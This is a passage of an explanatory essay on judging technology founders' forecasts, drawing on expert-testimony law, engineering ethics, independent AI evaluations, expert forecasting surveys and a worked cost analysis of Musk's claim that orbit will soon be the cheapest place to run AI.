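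An announcement may also be aimed at investors. A columnist in Ara, a Catalan newspaper, argues that Musk's fortune depends on what people expect his companies to become, so he has reason to keep creating expectations. Marcus similarly complains that Musk's errors always favour his companies' share prices. In 2024 an American judge dismissed a suit by investors who said Musk's self-driving dates had misled them. The judge accepted the argument by Tesla's lawyers that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

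Musk rejects this excuse. He has said that his dates have an even chance of being right, and in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* he complains that people don't realise that what he says "will come to pass". It seems fair to score him on those terms. His motives also make no difference to someone who relied on a date, such as a customer who paid for self-driving software in 2019 because Musk said he was certain it would be complete that year.

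A scorer should leave out deadlines that a leader gives only to staff. It would help if leaders gave two dates in public, one that their staff are working towards and one that they would bet on. NASA does something similar by budgeting its large projects for a cost and schedule that it has a 70% chance of meeting.

Motivating staff is a much weaker excuse for forecasts about AI in general than for forecasts about a leader's own company. Musk can push his own engineers to finish a model by a given month, but he can't set deadlines for other laboratories. If he announces that AI will outperform humans in every field by 2028, the people most likely to act on it are investors, legislators and students choosing a career, and they need his honest expectation.

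## Independent checks on a leader's claims

A track record helps only once enough predictions can be checked against results, and someone deciding whether to back a founder's plan usually can't wait that long. Juries also have to decide technical questions without waiting for results, often after hearing paid experts contradict each other. American judges therefore examine an expert's reasoning on each question before the jury hears it.

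### What an expert must show in court

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. A witness can qualify through experience as well as education, so an engineer without a degree may testify. But qualifying is only the first step. Under the text in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, the side that calls the expert must also show that four things are more likely than not:

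- the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, by the rules committee's reporter, Capra (2024), describes the six years of work that led to the current wording, which took effect in December 2023. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the committee thought that "many courts" had applied the old rule incorrectly. Judges had often left juries to decide whether an expert had enough data or had used a method properly, and the new text makes clear that the judge must decide this first. The committee also reworded the fourth requirement to cover the opinion itself, because experts with sound methods sometimes claimed more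 certainty than their methods supported. A founder who knows how fast AI is improving could make the same mistake by predicting a firm date from a trend.

### The tyre expert

The leading case on engineers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). In July 1993 a rear tyre blew out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan. The van overturned, killing one passenger and injuring others. The family sued the tyre's maker and relied on Dennis Carlson, who had a master's degree in mechanical engineering, ten years' experience at Michelin and a practice as a tyre-failure consultant. Carlson reasoned as follows:

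1. The tread had separated from the body of the tyre, which caused the blowout.
2. A defect usually causes such a separation, unless someone has driven on the tyre while it was underinflated or overloaded. That creates heat, which can weaken the bond.
3. Misuse of this kind leaves at least two of four signs: more wear at the tread's edges than at its centre, a groove where the tyre grips the wheel, discoloured sidewalls, and marks where the tyre rests against the rim.
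4. This tyre did not have two of the signs, so a defect was to blame.

The tyre was about five years old, bald in places, and had two badly repaired punctures. Carlson conceded that it showed all four signs slightly, but judged each too slight to count. His conclusion therefore depended on his ability to tell harmless marks from harmful ones by sight and touch.

The trial judge excluded Carlson's testimony. In the 1993 case Daubert v. Merrell Dow, the Supreme Court had told judges to make sure that scientific testimony was reliable. It suggested they consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether specialists had reviewed it, how often it went wrong and whether the field accepted it. An appeals court ruled that Daubert did not apply to Carlson, because he relied on experience rather than science. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that judges must check the testimony of every kind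 of expert and may use the Daubert questions for an engineer where they are useful.

The court asked whether Carlson's method could establish what had happened to this particular tyre. Nobody doubted his qualifications, or that experts can often identify misuse by inspecting a tyre. But Carlson claimed to interpret tiny differences in wear, yet could not say whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. He said he would ideally look at many similar tyres before judging an unusual groove, which he had not done. He formed his first conclusions from photographs. The court found no sign that other experts used his two-out-of-four test, and no published work that supported it.

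All nine justices agreed that judges must check engineers' testimony, though John Paul Stevens thought a lower court should have reviewed Carlson's evidence. A tyre defect may well have caused the accident, but Carlson's method could not establish that.

Carlson was a tyre engineer testifying about a tyre, and the court still required support beyond his word. A rocket engineer's forecast about AI needs at least as much. The court also remarked that nobody had argued Carlson would have reached the same conclusion, on the same grounds, in a report to Michelin. When a founder gives a date for an advance in AI, a listener can apply a similar test by asking whether he would approve a new engine on an equally weak argument.

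### Witnesses who stray

Satta thinks American legal scholars have focused on experts' methods and paid too little attention to whether a witness's expertise is in the right field. His main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988. Under Texas law, attempted murder required an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but a jury convicted Weeks of attempted murder after the court admitted four witnesses as experts on the virus.

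| Witness | Background | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Dowell | Infectious disease doctor | The chance of infection was low but not zero |
| Paul Cameron | Psychologist who had read about HIV | Saliva had infected about ten people |
| Lorraine Day | Orthopaedic surgeon who had studied AIDS on her own | There were documented cases |
| Richard Pollard (for the defence) | Virologist who ran HIV research | Nobody had shown that saliva could transmit HIV |

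Satta argues that the judge could have seen from Cameron's and Day's credentials and research records, without understanding virology, that they were outside their fields, and should not have let them testify. He uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's eight-level scale, which runs from laypeople to leaders of a field. Cameron and Day both belong on the third level, for scientists from other fields, and Pollard belongs on at least the sixth, for active researchers. The scale is crude, since a surgeon surely knows more about infection than a psychologist does. Excluding Cameron and Day also would not necessarily have saved Weeks, because the jury would still have heard Dowell, a doctor in the right field, say that infection was possible.

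A witness who admits she is speaking outside her field may still mislead the jury. Jurors can easily forget the admission after hours of testimony, and they may assume that a judge would not let her testify without the relevant expertise. Satta thinks jurors who notice a witness speaking outside her field have three reasons for doubt. The witness is probably less reliable. She either doesn't know her limits or isn't honest about them. The lawyers may also have called her because no real specialist would say what they wanted. The third reason is much weaker outside court, because a podcast host invites a famous founder to attract an audience, not because no specialist would agree to speak.

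### The engineers' own rule

The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to accept assignments only when education or experience has qualified them "in the specific technical fields involved". In one case reported by NSPE, its ethics board decided that a chemical engineer should not act as a county surveyor, although his licence made him legally eligible.

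The code lets an engineer take responsibility for a whole project, including parts outside their own specialism, if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical part sign it. This would be a sensible model for a company that builds both rockets and AI. Its chief executive could announce the plan, and the people who worked out the cooling and the chip supply could sign those figures. The code also lets engineers give technical opinions in public if they know the facts and the subject. If an interested party has inspired or paid for a statement, the engineer must identify that party and disclose any interest of their own. Engineers who write for the press must not imply that they did other people's work.

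Few technology founders have to follow any of this. The society's code is a professional standard, and most American states let engineers who work for manufacturers practise without a licence. Companies rely on their own checks instead, such as job interviews. In Munis (2026), *‘Don’t look at the résumé’*, Musk advises interviewers to trust a 20-minute conversation over an impressive CV. He admits he used to assume people from Google or Apple would succeed immediately at his companies, which he calls falling for "pixie dust". His advice may work when one engineer interviews another, but it is dangerous for a lay listener, who can't tell a fluent answer from a correct one.

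### What outside tests of AI can establish

The nearest equivalent to a court's examination of an AI product is a test by an outside group. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on many companies' models and publishes their scores, speeds and prices. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a set of original mathematics problems and keeps most of them secret so that models can't have learned the answers. METR, a non-profit organisation, measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then gives the same tasks to the model. If METR estimates that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people four hours, the model's "time horizon" is four hours.

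Independent measurement can correct honest mistakes as well as boasts. In 2025 METR studied 16 experienced programmers doing 246 tasks on software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved much since then, but the study shows how badly even experts can judge a tool's effect on their own work.

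Outside tests have weaknesses too. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a popular ranking site differed from the one it released to the public. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics problems and had access to most of them. Epoch AI later conceded that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Testers also depend on the companies for early access to models. A buyer should therefore prefer results that several groups have obtained on the public version.

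Even a perfect test of an AI model would not measure the chief executive's own expertise. The model could score high because the executive invented the training method, hired the person who did, or paid for more computing than anyone else. Grok's results, for example, are good evidence of what Musk's company can produce, but they don't show which of these explanations is correct.

An outsider can better assess a leader's own judgment from documents written before the outcome was known. In December 2018 Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google's DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources. The email shows that he understood early how much money AI research would need. His forecast can't be tested, because it assumed no dramatic change in resources and OpenAI raised $1 billion from Microsoft the next year. OpenAI also chose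 to publish the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, so it may not be typical of what he wrote.

### Asking many specialists at once

Product tests can't show when AI will transform office work, so researchers also collect specialists' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute started a regular panel in 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

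Most of the survey's questions have dates and measurable answers, so anyone will be able to check the forecasts. In early rounds, the typical expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips.

Many of the panel's forecasts can't be scored until 2030 or 2040, so an older tournament by the same institute is a better guide to how accurate such groups are. In 2022, the institute asked specialists and superforecasters how well AI would do on several tests by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI doing as well as it did.

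| What AI achieved by July 2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21% | 9% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43% | 20% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

The specialists did better than the superforecasters, but both groups expected too little progress. Adding more people would not have helped much. Suppose each forecaster's date is off by about ten years for individual reasons, and every date is also five years too late because of a shared assumption. Averaging 339 forecasts shrinks the individual error to about half a year (10 ÷ √339) but does not reduce the shared five-year error. The four professions on the current panel have given broadly similar forecasts, which could mean that they reached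 the same view independently or that they read the same reports.

Specialists can also change their minds quickly. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, their combined forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the second survey took part, and those who did may have had unusual views. Specialists can also have a financial interest in the views they express. Many AI researchers own shares in their employers, and an academic critic may have a book to sell.

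A panel of specialists is still a useful starting point for judging a founder's forecast, because it shows how unusual that forecast is. The panel's past errors are a reason to take earlier dates more seriously, but they don't support any particular date. A founder's date could still be ten years too early even if the specialists' dates were five years too late.

### Will orbit be the cheapest place to run AI?

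Some claims can be split into questions that different people can answer. One of Musk's boldest is that space will be "by far the cheapest place to put AI" within 36 months. He made the prediction in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in February 2026 as *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. Moments later he called space "the most economically compelling place" and said 30 months was more likely than 36. The deadline is therefore August 2028 or February 2029.

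"Cheapest" and "most economically compelling" are different claims. A company might sensibly pay more for a data centre in orbit if it would otherwise have to wait years for electricity on the ground. Most of Musk's argument supports the second claim. He said that electricity output is nearly flat outside China, that power companies are slow and that gas turbines are sold out through 2030. The first claim is easier to test, and it has five main parts.

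| Part | Who can judge it | What Musk's experience adds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch cost | Rocket engineers | A great deal |
| Power | Solar and satellite engineers | A good deal, from Starlink satellites and Tesla's energy business |
| Heat removal | Thermal engineers | Something, though Starlink satellites produce far less heat |
| Chip reliability | Chip and data centre engineers | Something, from xAI's data centres, but not from rockets |
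| Demand | Economists and AI companies | An owner's knowledge, and an owner's interest |

In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works out how cheap launches would have to be for data centres in orbit to match the cost of those on Earth. A data centre in orbit needs about 40 kilograms of equipment for each kilowatt of computing. On Earth, the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, not counting the chips. Matching that cost in orbit would leave $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is about $3,400 per kilogram.

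SpaceX is relying on its much larger rocket, Starship. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a more favourable analysis from a research organisation, assumes that Starship's booster costs $60 million and its upper stage $30 million. If each flies ten times, they cost $9 million per flight. Another $5 million for operations brings the total to $14 million, or about $93 per kilogram for a load of 150 tonnes. If SpaceX can reuse only the booster, the cost is $228 per kilogram.

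By early 2026 SpaceX had reflown a Starship booster but never a Starship upper stage, whose heat shield has to survive re-entry. Musk's experience deserves the most weight on reuse, because his company made reusable boosters routine when many rivals doubted it could. But SpaceX throws away the Falcon 9's upper stage, so that success is weaker evidence that it can reuse Starship's. Even if launches were free, SpaceX would have to build the satellites for less than Turyshev's limit.

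Musk said a solar panel produces about five times as much power in space as on the ground, and needs no batteries for the night. Forethought puts the advantage at three to five times, so his figure is at the top of that range. But Patel pointed out that energy accounts for only 10–15% of a data centre's total cost, and chips account for most of it. If a data centre on Earth costs $100, free electricity saves at most $15. Orbit is cheaper only if the satellites, launches and lost chips cost less than the company saves on electricity, land, buildings and cooling.

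Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. Turyshev calculates that one megawatt of computing would need 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panels, together about the area of a football pitch. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, so running it 20% hotter roughly doubles the heat it sheds (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Musk has suggested halving the radiators this way. The physics is right, but the World Economic Forum (2026) explains that the chips would have to run 50–70°C hotter, which today's chips could not withstand.

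Forethought thinks ordinary radiators would be cheap enough, at 2–5% of the total cost. It assumes that a kilogram of radiator can shed 170 to 360 watts, whereas Turyshev's figures imply about 100. Nobody has yet flown radiators as light as Forethought's on the scale required. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead proposes spreading the chips across the solar panels so that each panel sheds its own heat.

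Musk said that chips rarely fail once engineers have removed the faulty ones on the ground, so repairs would not be a problem. Forethought expects an orbital data centre to lose about 9% of its computing power a year to dead chips, radiation and mechanical faults. At that rate, about 62% would remain after five years (0.91⁵). Both figures will remain guesses until someone runs thousands of modern chips in orbit for several years.

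Chips also go out of date. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports on a later paper in which Turyshev considers replacing the computers every four years while keeping the solar panels. That would cut launch mass by 43% but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because the new chips are expensive.

Musk expects most AI computing to be inference, running finished models for users. Forethought agrees that inference would suit satellites better than training, which requires very fast connections between chips. Turyshev thinks the first good use is processing data that satellites collect themselves, because this reduces how much they must send to Earth. Tomaswick writes that backing up a model during training, at about a terabyte an hour, would take seven times the data link that Turyshev allows per megawatt. But a terabyte an hour is about 2.2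 gigabits a second, close to Turyshev's allowance of 2, so one of those figures must be wrong.

Forethought adds up the costs of a one-gigawatt data centre over five years. Its cheapest option on Earth, which uses solar power with gas backup, costs $36.8 billion.

| Launch cost per kilogram | Cost in orbit | Compared with the cheapest option on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $48.2 billion | 31% more |
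| $100 | $35.0 billion | 5% less |
| $50 | $30.3 billion | 18% less |

Even the best case falls well short of "by far the cheapest", and Turyshev's later paper is less favourable. According to Tomaswick, he finds that orbit would cost 19–29% more than Earth at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, and would break even only if electricity on the ground cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the industrial price in Texas.

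Sceptical specialists can exaggerate too. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, said computing in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on Earth. Using Forethought's figure for Earth, that would be nearly $3.7 trillion per gigawatt. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the satellites would have to cost about $90,000 per kilogram to reach that total, over 25 times the price per kilogram of a Falcon 9 launch. Her figure may be fair for a small prototype, but not for a large system.

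If Starship stays on schedule, Forethought expects running AI in orbit to cost the same as on Earth sometime between mid-2029 and mid-2031. Musk's deadline is February 2029, and his rocket projects have usually taken more than twice as long as he said. Orbit is therefore unlikely to be the cheapest place for AI by then, though it is quite possible that it will be competitive in the 2030s. The consultancy BCG considers launch close to ready and sees cooling and maintenance in orbit as the main bottlenecks. If BCG is right, the main obstacles lie outside launch, the part of the problem Musk knows most about.

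### A procedure for non-specialists

Someone with an evening to spare and no engineering training can do much of this for another claim:

1. Find the exact words and the date, preferably in a recording or transcript, and write down what would make the claim false.
2. Divide the claim into parts that different kinds of specialists could answer.
3. For each part, look for work the speaker has done personally, and keep it separate from what the company has done.
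4. Find at least two estimates by people who work in that field and don't depend on the speaker or a direct rival. Note what they assume as well as what they conclude.
5. Check the simple arithmetic, including that of the critics.
6. Be no more confident in the whole claim than in its weakest part, and choose an event that would change your mind.

The fourth step is the hardest because a search engine can find an expert to support almost any opinion, and a reader who already dislikes Musk may stop at the first critic. It helps to look for the best estimate on each side before deciding which to believe.

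When specialists disagree, a lay reader can use this procedure to learn why, but often not who is right. Forethought and Turyshev reach different answers at the same launch price partly because they assume different radiators. The reader can see this by comparing their figures, but only a thermal engineer can judge which radiator is realistic, and thermal engineers may disagree as well. The reader then faces Goldman's novice problem again, on a smaller question, and can only keep both answers in mind and wait for a test, such as the first large radiator in orbit or the tenth flight of the same Starship upper stage.

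An investor who must decide this month cannot wait, but she could work out what she would lose under each estimate and invest only what she could afford to lose if the less favourable one were right. The procedure also fails if the specialists agree and are all wrong, as most of them were about AI's progress in mathematics. She could not detect this from their estimates, so even a unanimous forecast about AI should have a wide margin for error.
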